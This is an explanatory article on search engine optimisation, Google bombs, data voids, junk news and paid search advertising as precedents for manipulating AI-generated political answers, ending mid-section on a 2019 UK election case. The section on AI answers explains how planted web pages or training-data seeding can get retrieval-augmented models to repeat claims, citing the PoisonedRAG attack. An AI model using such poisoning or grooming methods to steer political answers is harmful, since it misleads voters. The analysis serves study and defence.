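# Search engine optimisation and paid promotion as precedents for manipulating AI-generated political answers

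## How search results, search advertisements and AI answers are produced

Search engine optimisation (SEO) is the practice of changing web pages, or the links to them, so that a search engine ranks them higher. Businesses began using it in the 1990s, and campaigns, activists and governments have used it for more than twenty years to influence what people find when they look up a candidate or an issue. Some have also bought advertisements beside the results. Many people now ask a chatbot such as ChatGPT the same questions, or read the summary that Google generates above its search results. Both provide an AI answer, which is a text that a language model writes in reply to a question, often from web pages that the system has just looked up. Generative engine optimisation (GEO) is the newer practice of changing web content so that AI answers use, cite or favour it. Campaigns often call it answer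 engine optimisation (AEO).

How well search engine optimisation and paid promotion work on AI answers depends on how much technology AI answers share with search engines. They share a good deal, because most AI answers about current politics begin with a web search.

### Crawling, indexing and ranking

Google's search engine works in three stages: crawling, indexing and serving. In crawling, automated programs follow links from known pages to new ones and download what they find. In indexing, software analyses each page's text, images and title, groups pages with similar content and picks one page to represent each group. It may then store that page in a large database, the index. In serving, the engine finds pages in the index that match a user's query and ranks them by hundreds of factors, including the user's language and location. Google does not promise to crawl or index any site. It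 accepts no payment for ranking a page higher, so listings ranked this way are unpaid results.

Early search engines ranked pages largely by matching words, which was easy to exploit. In *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (1998), Google's founders, Brin and Page, reported that one major engine had answered the query "Bill Clinton" with a page containing a picture and the words "Bill Clinton Sucks". A word-matching program gives a high rank to a very short page that repeats the query. Brin and Page also noted that numerous companies already specialised in manipulating search engines for profit. Their own design relied on links from other people's pages, which were harder for a page's owner to control.

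Their measure, PageRank, works like academic citation with weights. A link from an important page counts for more, and a page that links to many others divides its influence among them. If pages T1 to Tn link to page A, then

PR(A) = (1 − d) + d × [PR(T1)/C(T1) + … + PR(Tn)/C(Tn)]

where C(T) is the number of links going out of page T and d is a constant, usually 0.85. Brin and Page explain it with a "random surfer" who clicks from link to link, sometimes gets bored and starts again on a random page. Pages where the surfer lands often have a high PageRank. The term 1 − d represents the random restarts, and it gives every page a little rank even if nobody links to it. Since each rank depends on other ranks, the computer starts from equal values and applies the formula over and over until the numbers settle.

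*Method for Node Ranking in a Linked Database* (Page, 2001), the patent on the method, gives an example with three pages. Page A links to B and C, B links only to C, and C links only to A. Without random restarts, the pages' shares settle at 0.4 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.4 for C. These shares stay fixed because A receives all of C's 0.4, B receives half of A's 0.4, and C receives the other half plus B's 0.2. With restarts and d at 0.85, the formula above gives ranks of about 1.16 for A, 0.64 for B and 1.19 for C, which average 1.

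Suppose that the owner of B creates a fourth page whose only link goes to B. Nobody links to the new page, so its rank is only 0.15, but it passes 85% of that to B. Once the gain has circulated through the loop of links, B's rank rises from 0.64 to 0.89. A and C also rise, but proportionally less. People build link farms because they can repeat this gain with thousands of worthless pages. Lawrence Page saw the danger early. His related patent, *Method for scoring documents in a linked database*, proposed sending the random restarts only to a few important pages, which would leave newly made pages with no rank to pass on.

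PageRank measures how important a page is, but not what it is about. The clickable words of a link, called link text or anchor text, help to show that. Google credited those words to the page the link pointed to because, according to Brin and Page, they often describe a page more accurately than the page itself does. As a result, a page can match a search for words that appear nowhere on it. If enough people link to a politician's page with the same insulting phrase, they can associate the phrase with the page without editing it. Pranksters made "Google bombs" this way. PageRank has since changed a lot, though Google still lists it among its core ranking systems.

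### Accepted optimisation and spam

Most SEO is routine, and search companies encourage it. Google's *Search Engine Optimization (SEO) Starter Guide* recommends clear titles, descriptive link text, and wording that anticipates what readers will type. It also recommends promoting the site. The effects may take a few hours or several months to appear.

Google defines spam as techniques that deceive users or manipulate its search systems into featuring content prominently. Examples include buying links to gain rank, posting optimised links in forum comments, hiding white text on a white background, showing the crawler a different version of a page from the one people see ("cloaking"), and publishing large numbers of unoriginal pages mainly to rank. Google looks for these practices with automated systems and some human review, and may rank offending sites lower or omit them from results. On 15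 May 2026 it made explicit that the same policies cover attempts to manipulate its AI answers. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* describes this change as an application of existing rules.

Whether a practice counts as spam depends largely on its purpose. Google permits paid links that are marked as sponsored, but an unmarked link that a campaign has paid for may look identical in the page's code to one that a blogger added out of admiration. Google therefore has to infer motives from patterns. A page about a candidate is not spam just because it is one-sided, and a campaign that publishes clear, well-organised, highly partisan material is doing ordinary SEO.

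### The advertising auction

Sponsored results get their places by a separate process. Each time someone searches, Google runs auctions for the advertising positions on the page, and advertisers compete on a score called Ad Rank. Google's *About Ad Rank* lists six factors in this score: the bid (the most the advertiser will pay for a click), the quality of the advertisement and of the page it leads to, minimum thresholds, the closeness of the competition, the context of the search, and the expected effect of extras such as a phone number.

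Google does not publish the exact calculation, but suppose, as a simplified version, that the score is the bid multiplied by the number of clicks expected per hundred showings. Advertiser X bids $4 and expects 2 clicks, which gives a score of 8. Advertiser Y bids $3 and expects 4 clicks, which gives 12. Advertiser Z bids $6 but expects only 0.5 clicks, which gives 3. If an advertisement needs a score of 10 to appear above the unpaid results and 5 to appear at all, Y appears at the top, X appears further down, and Z does not appear, despite bidding the most. Marketers often write the formula as bid times Quality Score, the 1-to-10 grade that advertisers see in their accounts, but Jellyfish's *Google Ad Rank and how to improve it* points out that Google says it does not use that grade in the auction.

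Money matters, but a relevant advertisement can outrank a richer rival's, and Google's *Ad Rank* confirms that a lower bid can win a higher position at a lower price. "Quality" here covers usefulness and relevance to the search, expected clicks and how easy the page is to use, but not the accuracy of political claims.

### From a question to an AI answer

AI answers come from a large language model, a program that writes using patterns it has learned from an enormous body of text. This learning, called training, takes place before anyone asks a question. A model can answer from its training alone, but then it has no sources to cite and no information about later events. Most systems therefore add retrieval, which means searching for pages to use in the answer. Engineers call this combination of searching and writing retrieval-augmented generation, or grounding.

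*Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes* (Mochizuki and Noguchi, 2026) describes the general process. The model first turns the user's question into several search queries, a step Google calls "query fan-out". In Google's example, someone asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds, and the system may search for the best herbicides, ways to remove weeds without chemicals, and ways to prevent them. A question about a party's position on economic regulation might likewise become searches for its platform, its leaders' recent statements and press coverage. A search engine then returns the top-ranked pages for each query. The searches run in parallel and the system then merges the results, according to remarks by Google's Nikola Todorovic reported by Search Engine Journal. The system condenses the pages into extracts or summaries, and the model writes one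 answer from them, adding citations as it writes. The number of citations varies by sentence, from none to several.

A model, rather than the user, writes the search queries that determine which pages are retrieved. Anyone who wants a page to reach the answer therefore has to make it rank for queries whose wording they can only guess. Google tells site owners not to create a separate page for every likely variation, and treats doing so as spam when the main purpose is to manipulate its answers.

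Retrieved pages are also easier to trace than text used in training. A retrieved page can appear as a link that readers and researchers can follow, and it can begin to influence answers once the search engine has indexed it. Text absorbed in training carries no label, and its influence lasts until the company retrains or adjusts the model. A single answer draws on both, because the model uses its training to write the search queries and to reword the extracts. When a sentence has no citation, nobody outside the company can easily tell where it came from.

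### Three routes for an outsider

An outsider can try to change an AI answer through the training data, the retrieved pages or advertisements.

Publishers can try to influence AI answers through training data by posting material that AI companies may collect for a future model. Publishing mainly for this purpose, or so that AI systems will retrieve the material, is called seeding or LLM grooming. The training route is slow and hard to target because publishers don't know which pages a company will keep or how much difference those pages will make among so many others. If it works, though, it could affect answers even when the system doesn't run a search.

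Retrieved pages offer a quicker way to alter an answer. Mochizuki and Noguchi state two conditions for a page to do this, which they call the retrieval condition and the generation condition. First, the system must retrieve the page, which on the open web means that the page ranks high for one of the model's queries. Second, the model must use the page, so that its content appears in the answer.

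Meeting the retrieval condition depends largely on conventional SEO. In May, Google (2026) announced a guide to AI search for site owners, whose main message is that SEO still applies because Google's AI features draw on its ordinary ranking systems. The condition is easiest to meet in a data void, a search term with so little reliable material that a few pages can dominate the results. Google acknowledges that data voids can bring lower-quality information into its AI summaries, and says it has limited how often summaries appear for such searches.

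The generation condition is newer, and the first academic paper on GEO focused on it, testing how to write a page so that a model uses more of the page. Mochizuki and Noguchi's data suggest that this condition is stricter in some systems than in others. They asked three AI systems about party positions and compared the share of links to the party's own websites in ordinary search results with the share in the answers' citations. On questions about American parties out of power, the two shares differed by an average of 38.6 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 15.8 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 seems to have filtered the search results more heavily. The comparison is rough because the companies do not disclose which search engines they use, so the researchers used Brave as a substitute. Part of the gap may come from differences between the search engines.

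A small amount of text can be enough to satisfy both conditions. Mochizuki and Noguchi cite an earlier attack, PoisonedRAG, in which researchers placed a few false documents in a database and got AI systems to repeat the falsehood, for instance about who runs OpenAI. The researchers could add their documents directly to the database, and they targeted questions with one short answer. On the open web, a planted page must first outrank others, and a question about a candidate's record seldom has one short answer. However, Mochizuki and Noguchi also cite experiments which found that when sources conflict, a system tends to favour the claim with more support but may repeat the minority claim as well, which may be enough for a manipulator who only wants an accusation mentioned.

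The remaining route is advertising. An advertiser can pay to place a message next to an AI answer, much as on a search results page. It is less clear whether payment could also change the answer itself. OpenAI, which sells advertisements in ChatGPT, says that they do not influence ChatGPT's answers, a rule it calls answer independence.

An AI answer merges sources that a search results page lists separately. Google generally shows no more than two listings from the same site among its top results, according to its guide to ranking. Someone who looks up a candidate therefore usually sees several publishers, each under its own name, and a hostile page that reaches the top may still sit directly above the candidate's own site and a newspaper's profile. In an AI answer, the model determines which claims to keep and how much space each one gets, and a sentence taken from an anonymous website can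 read exactly like one taken from a newspaper. Merging sometimes hinders manipulation, since the model may leave out the planted claim or put a contradiction next to it. But if the answer includes the claim, the reader has to open a link to find out who made it.

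## Unpaid manipulation of political search results by Google bombs and junk news

In the early 2000s, bloggers discovered that they could create a Google bomb by agreeing to use the same words in their links. By 2016, partisan and conspiratorial websites were successfully filling data voids with their own pages. Neither method required paying the search engine.

### "Miserable failure" and "waffles"

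In October 2003 the blogger George Johnston began encouraging visitors to link the words "miserable failure" to George W. Bush's biography on the White House website. Dick Gephardt, a Democrat running for president, had been using the phrase against the administration for about a month. Roughly six weeks after Johnston began, the biography was Google's first result for the phrase. This took possibly as few as 32 blogs, according to National Review's *Google Gap* (2007), or at most a few hundred links, according to Search Engine Watch. In April 2004 Ken Jacobson, a law student in Pittsburgh, retaliated with a successful campaign to link "waffles" to the website of Bush's opponent, John Kerry, whose critics accused him of changing his positions.

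Both bombs succeeded because hardly anyone was competing for the words. Moulton and Carattini (2007) explained in *A quick word about Googlebombs*, Google's own account of the practice, that it rarely works for common searches because a lack of relevant results is part of what makes a bomb possible. "Waffles" is an ordinary word, but David Berkowitz of the marketing firm 360i said in ABC News' *Google Bombing Politicians* (2006) that it also had little competition. The target pages belonged to a president and a senator and probably had plenty of links already, so the pranksters only had to connect them to the phrases.

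But someone who wanted to learn about Kerry would have typed his name, not "waffles". Many of the people who saw these results had presumably heard about the joke and looked it up.

Google left the bombs alone for years. Mikkelson, the founder of the fact-checking site Snopes, quotes its early response: "We just reflect the opinion on the Web". In 2005 the company added that it did not condone the practice but was reluctant to alter results by hand. *Google bombing from a time perspective* (2007) followed up nine once-successful bombs that were between 10 and 40 months old in August 2005, and found that six of the target pages still held top positions. How well a bomb lasted seemed to depend on its type (humorous, self-promoting or ideological) and on the community behind it.

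In January 2007 Google introduced software to defuse Google bombs. Moulton and Carattini wrote that more and more people were mistaking the results for Google's own opinion. Although they knew of fewer than a hundred famous bombs, they preferred software to manual editing because it could also find bombs in other languages. Searches for a bombed phrase now typically returned articles about the prank. A BBC report replaced Bush's page, which had been the first result for "miserable failure" for about three years.

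Google's fix did not catch every bomb. Matt Cutts, who led Google's work against web spam, described two separate programs in *Detecting Googlebombs*. One searched the entire index for bombs, and Google ran it only five or six times in 2008. The other ran all the time and reduced the effect of the bombs that the first had found. A bomb that the detection program missed could therefore work again. This happened in January 2009, as Barack Obama took office, when a search for the single word "failure" again returned a White House page. Bush's staff had tried to remove the original bomb by redirecting his biography to a page about all US presidents. According to Search Engine Land's *Obama Is “Failure” At Google & “Miserable Failure” At Yahoo*, a further redirect by Obama's staff then passed the old links on to Obama. On Yahoo, Obama's biography ranked second for "miserable failure", behind Bush's,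 as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Bush administration hands off ‘failure’ Google bombs to Obama* (2009).

Google stopped searches for "failure" from leading to Obama's page soon after Danny Sullivan of Search Engine Land wrote about the problem, and Sullivan asked how automatic the fix was. Cutts replied that the publicity had prompted Google to run its detection program again, but the program, not an employee, had flagged the phrase. A reader commented under the post that "white house failure" still led to Obama's page.

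### Negative articles and candidates' names in 2006

Chris Bowers, a liberal blogger at MyDD, tried using link text to influence the searches that voters really make. In October 2006, about two weeks before the midterm elections, he announced a plan on the blog Daily Kos (2006) that covered 70 House and Senate races. Volunteers would find the most damaging article about each Republican candidate from a news source that readers would consider non-partisan. Bloggers would then link the candidate's name to that article whenever they mentioned the candidate. Bowers also planned to buy Google advertisements for the articles. Volunteers found all 70 articles in less than five hours.

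Bowers later cut the list to about 50 because some of the articles seemed too partisan, according to Silicon Valley Watcher's *liberal bloggers drop a google bomb*. Most of those he kept were ordinary news stories. The one about John Hostettler, an Indiana congressman, reported that police had cited him for carrying a concealed gun at an airport. Bowers advised bloggers to put the links in their page templates, which would add them to every post they had ever written, according to MediaPost's *Dem Bloggers Ready 'Google Bomb' Campaign*.

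Berkowitz expected the plan to fail for most candidates because many news articles and websites already competed in searches for their names, and links had little time to build up. Berkowitz thought lesser-known candidates were the most vulnerable because searches for them returned fewer pages.

By the bloggers' own count, which cpd relayed on the blog e.politics, 36 of the 52 articles reached the first page of results for the candidate's name, many of them in the top five. Independent reports broadly support this. WORLD's *Tactless tactics* found the chosen article in fourth place for Bob Corker, a Senate candidate in Tennessee, and Silicon Valley Watcher found one in seventh place for Clay Shaw, a Florida congressman. Zeller (2006), in *Gaming the Search Engine, in a Political Season*, answered "yes — somewhat" when asked whether the campaign had worked. However, the articles seldom ranked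 first, and William Beutler, an analyst of political blogs, told National Review that most people click on the first link or two and very few get as far as the eighth.

It is also hard to know how much of this the links caused. A newspaper story about a candidate's scandal might have reached the first page anyway during an election, and the bloggers had no comparison group of similar articles that they did not link to. National newspapers also covered the campaign, which may have brought in more links.

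In September 2007, ten months after the election and eight months after Google's fix, the chosen article about Jim Ryun, a former Kansas congressman, still ranked sixth in searches for his name. This makes sense given Moulton and Carattini's definition of a Google bomb as an attempt to make someone else's site rank for an obscure or meaningless search. An article about Ryun is a relevant result for his name, however it got there, so software that looks for mismatches between phrases and pages is unlikely to catch it.

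Nobody measured an effect on voters. Bowers had conceded that the project might not swing many votes, but pointed out that in 1994 Republicans had taken 25 seats from Democrats by fewer than 10,000 votes. Ryun narrowly lost in 2006, and his son Drew, a former Republican official, believed the article had played some part but did not know how large a part. The election also took place amid widely reported Republican scandals. Beutler doubted that such links told people much they didn't already know. One later link, for example, drew attention to John McCain's support for the Iraq war.

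### Candidates' names in 2008 and after

In *The Battle for the 2008 US Congressional Elections on the Web*, Metaxas and Mustafaraj considered the effect of the 2006 campaign impossible to measure because no archive of the web was complete enough. They therefore collected their own data for the next congressional elections, starting in June 2008. They chose 59 closely contested races, 11 for the Senate and 48 for the House, and used a program to search Google regularly for each candidate's name and save the top 20 results.

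Candidates' campaign sites, their Wikipedia entries and, for those already in office, their official congressional sites dominated the top search positions.

| Position | Campaign site | Congressional site | Wikipedia entry | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.5% | 38.6% | 4.6% | 96.7% |
| 2 | 44.7% | 27.9% | 21.3% | 93.9% |
| 3 | 36.9% | 11.1% | 26.7% | 74.8% |
| 4 | 15.6% | 3.8% | 32.9% | 52.3% |
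| 5 | 6.0% | 1.5% | 14.0% | 21.5% |

The top results hardly changed during the campaign. For 76 of the 118 candidates, the same page stayed in first place throughout. Political blogs almost never appeared. Of 40 that had been influential in 2004, only 14 turned up, and together they made up 0.74% of the results. However, blogs supplied at least 30% of the links to the pages that Google returned.

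The one striking exception was a negative page about the Republican Senate candidate in Louisiana. It rose from eighth place in early June to second in mid-August and stayed there until the end, behind only the candidate's Wikipedia entry. Metaxas and Mustafaraj traced the links to the page and found strong support from liberal bloggers. So a name search could still be vulnerable more than a year after Google's fix.

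That fix may explain little of the stability elsewhere. Metaxas and Mustafaraj had no comparable records from 2006, and they knew of no open campaign against congressional candidates in 2008 that would have tested Google's defences. Bowers had moved on to the presidential race. Calitics' *Searching for John McCain* reproduced his request that bloggers link McCain's name to one of nine critical articles. The tactic returned to congressional races in 2010, with a list of 98 Republicans, according to Watching America's *Googlebombing To “Kill” Midterm Candidates?* (2010). The simplest explanation for the stable results is that candidates' own sites and Wikipedia entries already had many links, which made them hard to displace.

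Because Wikipedia ranks high in these searches and almost anyone can edit it, campaigns could also influence what searchers read without changing any page's ranking. Shortly before McCain announced Sarah Palin as his running mate, someone apparently close to Palin revised her entry. Searches for her name then rose enormously.

Junk news has also rarely ranked high in searches for candidates' names. *Disinformation optimised* (Bradshaw, 2019) cites a study by Metaxa-Kakavouli and Torres-Echeverry of the top ten results for congressional candidates over 26 weeks before the 2016 election. Only 1.5% of the links led to sites that the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had flagged as fake news. That figure would not include the sort of article Bowers promoted, which came from a real newspaper.

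### How data voids arise and who fills them

For obscure phrases, close to the reverse is true. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) explained why. Golebiewski worked on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, and boyd worked at Microsoft Research. A search engine learns what to return from the pages that exist and from what earlier users clicked on. It has plenty of both for a search like "basketball", but when it has little of either, as with a rare phrase, it returns whatever matches, even if the quality is poor.

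Golebiewski and boyd give the example of Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas community of roughly 500 people. Most of the first page of search results for the name consisted of pages that weather, property and directory services generate automatically for every town in the country. Bing recorded only a handful of searches for the name in February 2018, and the researchers suspected that they had made those themselves. Someone with a new website and a little SEO could easily have reached the first page. Getting anyone to search for the name would have been harder. The researchers suggest that a manipulator could mention it on talk radio, or edit a Wikipedia entry to say that somebody came from there.

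News events can supply the audience instead. Hardly anyone had searched for Sutherland Springs, another small Texas community, until a gunman attacked a church there in November 2017. Within hours, people on Twitter and Reddit were linking the town, and then the gunman, to "Antifa", a label for militant left-wing activists. They got the claim onto the first page of results and into the search box's suggestions. Newsweek then ran a headline attributing the story to far-right media, but search results cut it off after "'Antifa' Responsible for Sutherland Springs Murders". VICE and Snopes published corrections. Journalists soon fill a void like this with coverage, but by then people who searched early have seen the false version, and even a correction repeats the association.

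Other voids last for years because reputable publishers don't use the phrase, as was the case with "black on white crime". Dylann Roof, who murdered nine Black churchgoers in Charleston in 2015, wrote that he had typed those words into Google and found the website of a white supremacist group, the Council of Conservative Citizens, and that he had "never been the same since that day". This is his own account of how his views changed, and it can't show what he would have done without the search. After the murders, news coverage of the phrase added other viewpoints to the results. White nationalists then opened another void by moving to a new phrase, "white victims of crimes by blacks".

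Questions whose answers seem too obvious to need a page can also have this problem. In December 2016, Google's first result for whether the Holocaust really happened was a neo-Nazi article denying it, and similar pages ranked third, fifth, seventh and ninth. Bradshaw recounts that they stayed prominent until Google began demoting such sites. Golebiewski and boyd argue that removing bad pages isn't enough, because new ones can replace them if nobody publishes anything better.

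### Phrases that people are told to search for

Some groups invent the search term as well as the pages people find with it. The Resource Centre on Media Freedom in Europe's (2019) summary of a later version of the data voids report gives the example of "crisis actors". Members of conspiracy forums began using the term for survivors and parents after the 2012 shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School. It reached national news six years later, after a different shooting, and people who looked it up could find material that the conspiracy theorists had prepared. The report also warned about outdated terms that some people still search for but reputable writers no longer use.

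In Tripodi and Moeller (2025), *Data Voids and Echo Chambers*, the published version of a talk, the sociologist Francesca Tripodi describes two parts of the process by which such phrases spread. Keyword curation means choosing a phrase and surrounding it with content. Strategic signalling means getting trusted people to repeat it. Publishing pages is not enough, because nobody will search for a meaningless phrase, so the method depends on podcasts, radio, television and politicians. Speakers often tell their audience not to trust the media and to look things up for themselves. Tripodi compares the effect to that of self-assembled furniture, which people value more because they have put work into it.

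Tripodi's main example is "stop the steal", the slogan of people who falsely claimed that fraud had decided the 2020 presidential election. Google's search data show a small rise in searches for it before the 2016 election, another around the 2018 elections and a peak just before the 2020 vote. Searches surged again shortly before 6 January 2021, when supporters of Donald Trump stormed the US Capitol. In the preceding days, Google suggested "steal rally" to people who typed "stop the", and the results directed them to the nearest rally. Tripodi concludes that years of repetition had let the slogan's promoters trick the search engine.

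The evidence for deliberate manipulation is weaker here than in the 2006 campaign, for which Bowers published the plan. Search engines base their suggestions on what other people type, and a large political movement announcing rallies would produce many such searches anyway. The early rises show that the phrase was circulating in 2016, but not that anyone was already preparing it for 2020.

Tripodi has better evidence that political views affect the search terms people choose. She and a graduate student met 52 people in five North Carolina libraries, described situations to them and asked them to search for information on a laptop with no personal profile. In one situation, a friend was considering an abortion. Almost all the participants who would support the friend searched for "Planned Parenthood", "abortion near me" or "abortion" with the name of the state. Those who would not support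 the friend used more varied terms, such as ones for adoption or counselling. A manipulator can therefore reach a particular audience by writing pages in that audience's vocabulary.

Tripodi also gives an informal example about voting. A search for "Noncitizen voting rights Washington State" returned state and county government sites, while the main result for "illegal alien voter fraud Spokane WA" was a newspaper article almost twenty years old. An AI system that writes its own search queries could replace the second wording with the first and find better sources, or it could keep the loaded words and retrieve the same article.

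### How long junk news sites kept their rankings

Bradshaw measured how well this kind of publishing worked on a larger scale, using the 29 "junk news" websites that were most shared on social media around the 2018 US midterms. Trained coders had labelled a site junk news if it failed at least three of five tests, which covered professional standards, style, credibility, bias and whether the site imitated real news outlets. Most of the 29 leaned right. SpyFu, a company that tracks search rankings for marketers, supplied 88,662 search terms for which one of the sites had appeared in Google's top 50 results between January 2016 and March 2019.

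Junk news sites rarely ranked first. The first-place terms in Bradshaw's table total about 4,600, roughly one in twenty of the terms in the data, and three sites accounted for well over half of them: Breitbart (1,006), the Daily Caller (957) and ZeroHedge (807). Many of the most dependable terms were the sites' own names. Someone who types "breitbart" into Google is usually trying to reach Breitbart, so a first-place ranking for that term is better evidence of a loyal readership than of manipulation.

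The remaining first-place terms included many that looked like data voids, such as "Obama illegal alien", "gun control myths" and "Mexicans suck". Sites generally held first place for these less steadily than for their own names. The terms for which sites stayed first for more than 30 weeks included odd ones such as "feminizing uranium". Bradshaw suggests that better sources eventually filled most of the political voids, or that Google demoted the sites. Each term also has a small audience, so a site needs a great many obscure phrases to match the reach of one popular search.

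The number of search terms for which the junk news sites appeared in Google's results fell sharply from August 2017, after Google announced changes to its ranking system and other measures against junk news. Over the same period, the visibility of eight mainstream news organisations, including CNN, Fox News and the New York Times, gradually rose. This comparison makes it unlikely that the fall was due to people losing interest in political news, and it is the best evidence in the study that Google's changes worked. But Google makes hundreds of changes a year, and nobody outside the company can tell which one was responsible. After almost a year, the leading junk news sites had regained some visibility but remained well below their level around the 2016 election.

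The sites had a financial reason to keep trying, because many sold advertising space and visits from search were therefore worth money. By SpyFu's estimates, the median value of a site's unpaid search traffic was $5,160 in the month of the 2016 election, about $3,907 around the 2018 midterms, and only about $1,667 around the 2018 State of the Union address. Paid traffic was much less important. Only two of the 29 sites bought Google advertisements, and one of them, CNSNews, averaged about 600 clicks a month from its advertisements and 146,000 from unpaid results.

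SpyFu estimated these visits with a commercial formula that it does not fully disclose. The estimates don't show how many visitors believed what they read or whether any voted differently. Many had searched for a site by name, so they probably knew what it published and may well have agreed with it already. The people most likely to change their minds would be those who found a site through an unfamiliar phrase, and Bradshaw's data suggest there were relatively few of them.

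## Paid listings and political advertisements in search engines

The bloggers and junk news sites that influenced political searches mostly did so without paying Google. But search companies had been selling prominent positions since the 1990s, and parties and candidates began buying them too. A buyer can put a new page at the top of the results almost immediately, even for a popular search, instead of waiting months for SEO to work.

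### Brin and Page's warning about advertising

Google's founders, Brin and Page, predicted in an appendix to their 1998 paper, before the company sold any advertising, that search engines that depended on it would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers". As an example, they said that a search for "cellular phone" on their prototype returned, among the top results, a study of how phone calls distract drivers, which PageRank had ranked highly. They thought a company selling phone advertisements would have struggled to justify that result to its advertisers.

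"The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine", Sergey Brin and Larry Page's 1998 paper on Google, cites the search engine OpenText, which had reportedly sold the top positions for particular searches and caused an uproar. Brin and Page expected the market to tolerate subtler bias, such as a small ranking bonus for friendly companies and a small penalty for their competitors, which outsiders would find very difficult to detect.

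A search engine could also profit from leaving its unpaid results poor. Brin and Page noticed that one major engine did not return a large airline's home page in searches for the airline's name. The airline had bought an expensive advertisement on that search. With better results, it would not have needed the advertisement, and the engine would have lost the revenue.

Brin and Page wanted at least one competitive search engine to be transparent and academic. Google became a business instead, and began selling advertisements in 2000. The journalist John Battelle reprinted the appendix in *For What It's Worth* (2007), partly because he saw more and more advertisements in Google's results.

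### From sold positions to labelled advertisements

GoTo.com, which opened in 1998, ranked its listings by how much advertisers bid on a search term, with the highest bidder first. Each advertiser paid its bid whenever someone clicked, and GoTo.com showed users the bid next to each listing. Google later adopted payment per click but did not rank by price alone. In the earlier example of three advertisers, GoTo.com would have put Z first for bidding $6, whereas Google would not have shown Z at all.

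GoTo.com changed its name to Overture and supplied paid listings to other search engines. *Regulation of Paid Listings* (2004), a law article, cites a June 2001 New York Times story reporting that paid placement was catching on. In July 2001 Commercial Alert, an American consumer group, complained to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law. It accused seven companies, including Microsoft, AltaVista and AOL Time Warner but not Google, of inserting advertisements into search results without saying so.

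In its reply, the FTC (2002) used "paid placement" for programmes in which a site pays to rank higher than its relevance alone would allow. "Paid inclusion" meant paying to enter the search engine's index, or to have the crawler visit sooner or more often. Paid inclusion does not necessarily change a site's ranking, and the FTC's staff thought it could even help users by adding pages to the index. But they wanted search companies to explain the practice and prominently disclose any effect on rankings.

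The staff reasoned that people had learned to expect rankings based on relevance, so an unlabelled paid listing could deceive them just as an infomercial can when it looks like an independent television programme. The seven companies ran 12 search sites, 11 of which already separated paid placements from other results. Many used labels that the staff found promising, such as "Sponsored Links", but others used vague labels, such as "Spotlight" or "Resources", or none. The staff found no adequate explanation of paid inclusion.

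Federal Trade Commission staff recommended no formal action and instead wrote to search companies asking them to label paid results more clearly. AltaVista, Terra Lycos and AOL replied that their disclosures were already adequate, according to WilmerHale's *Federal Trade Commission and Trademark Owners Call for Changes*.

Most users at the time did not know that positions in search results could be bought. The FTC cited a survey by the American organisation Consumers Union in which 60% of internet users had not heard of the practice, and one for the BBC in which 71% of British users were unaware of it. When Consumers Union explained the practice to people, 80% said that disclosure was important, but 56% said that a clear label would make no difference to whether they used the search engine. Search engines that labelled paid listings poorly therefore had little reason to fear losing users.

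In June 2013 the FTC sent search companies updated guidance on labelling advertisements (Engle, 2013). The recipients included Google, Yahoo, AOL, Bing and 20 popular shopping and travel sites, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *FTC warns Google, Yahoo, and Bing against 'deceiving' users*. The FTC wrote that the features separating advertisements from other results had become less noticeable, and that nearly half of searchers did not recognise the advertisements at the top of the page. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Updates Guidance to Search Engine Industry* (2013) reported that the FTC saw this as declining compliance with its 2002 advice.

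### How many users recognise sponsored results

*An Empirical Investigation on Search Engine Ad Disclosure* (Lewandowski, Kerkmann and colleagues, 2017) reports a test that a market research firm ran in December 2013 with 1,000 people who represented Germany's online population. Participants saw five screenshots of Google results. They had to mark every advertisement on three of them and every unpaid result on the other two.

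| Screenshot | What to mark | Marked everything correctly | Made at least one mistake of this kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred page | Advertisements | 25.8% | 12.4% marked an unpaid result as an advertisement |
| Help with taxes | Advertisements | 35.0% | 18.0% marked an unpaid result as an advertisement |
| "Buy glasses" | Unpaid results | 19.0% | 27.6% marked an advertisement as unpaid |
| "Vivienne Westwood" | Advertisements | 15.8% | 31.9% marked an unpaid result as an advertisement |
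| "Buy laptop" | Unpaid results | 7.6% | 29.4% marked an advertisement as unpaid |

The figures for entirely correct answers probably overstate users' confusion. Participants who missed even one advertisement failed the task, and some may simply have stopped looking. On the laptop page, participants also had to know that a box of Google Shopping results was unpaid, although a row of paid product pictures appeared on the same page. Somewhat more than a quarter of participants mistook advertisements for unpaid results on the glasses and laptop pages, which provide the best measure of that error.

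About 91% of the participants rated themselves good or very good at using Google, but those who chose "very good" recognised advertisements no better than those who chose "good". Knowing how Google makes money mattered more than self-rated skill. On the tax page, only 14.7% of those who did not know this identified every advertisement and nothing else.

The Hamburg researchers also tested whether this affected what people chose, by asking the same participants to pick results for a calamari recipe. One randomly chosen group saw a page on which the first two results were labelled as advertisements, and the other group saw the same results without labels. On the labelled page, 40.3% of those who had struggled to identify advertisements in the earlier tasks chose the first result, compared with 21.6% of those who had done well. On the unlabelled page, there was no significant difference between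 those who had struggled and those who had done well. People who notice a label therefore seem to avoid the result, which gives advertisers a reason to prefer labels that few people notice.

More recent surveys suggest that the problem has continued. In *Misplaced trust?*, Schultheiß and Lewandowski (2021) surveyed 2,012 German internet users and found that those who knew least about search engines were more likely to trust and use Google. *Adults' Media Use and Attitudes Report 2025* (2025), from the communications regulator Ofcom, found that 51% of search engine users in Britain could identify sponsored links, with 37% of those aged 16 to 24 able to do so and 59% of those over 65. Ofcom's *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026) reported that 81% of adults were confident that they could recognise advertising, but that question covered advertising in general,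 so the result is not directly comparable with the 51%.

None of these tests used political advertisements. The German screenshots showed desktop pages, and Google has since changed its design. The problem may be worse on phones, because people pay more visual attention to search advertisements there than on desktop screens, according to Search Studies' *Search ads*.

### The Conservative site about Labour's manifesto

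Britain's Labour Party published its manifesto on 21 November 2019, three weeks before a general election. According to Kennedy (2019), in *UK general election*, the governing Conservative Party had registered labourmanifesto.co.uk three days earlier and updated the site during Labour's launch. On the page, the Conservatives claimed to give readers all they needed to know about the manifesto and warned that a Labour government would mean higher taxes and two more referendums.

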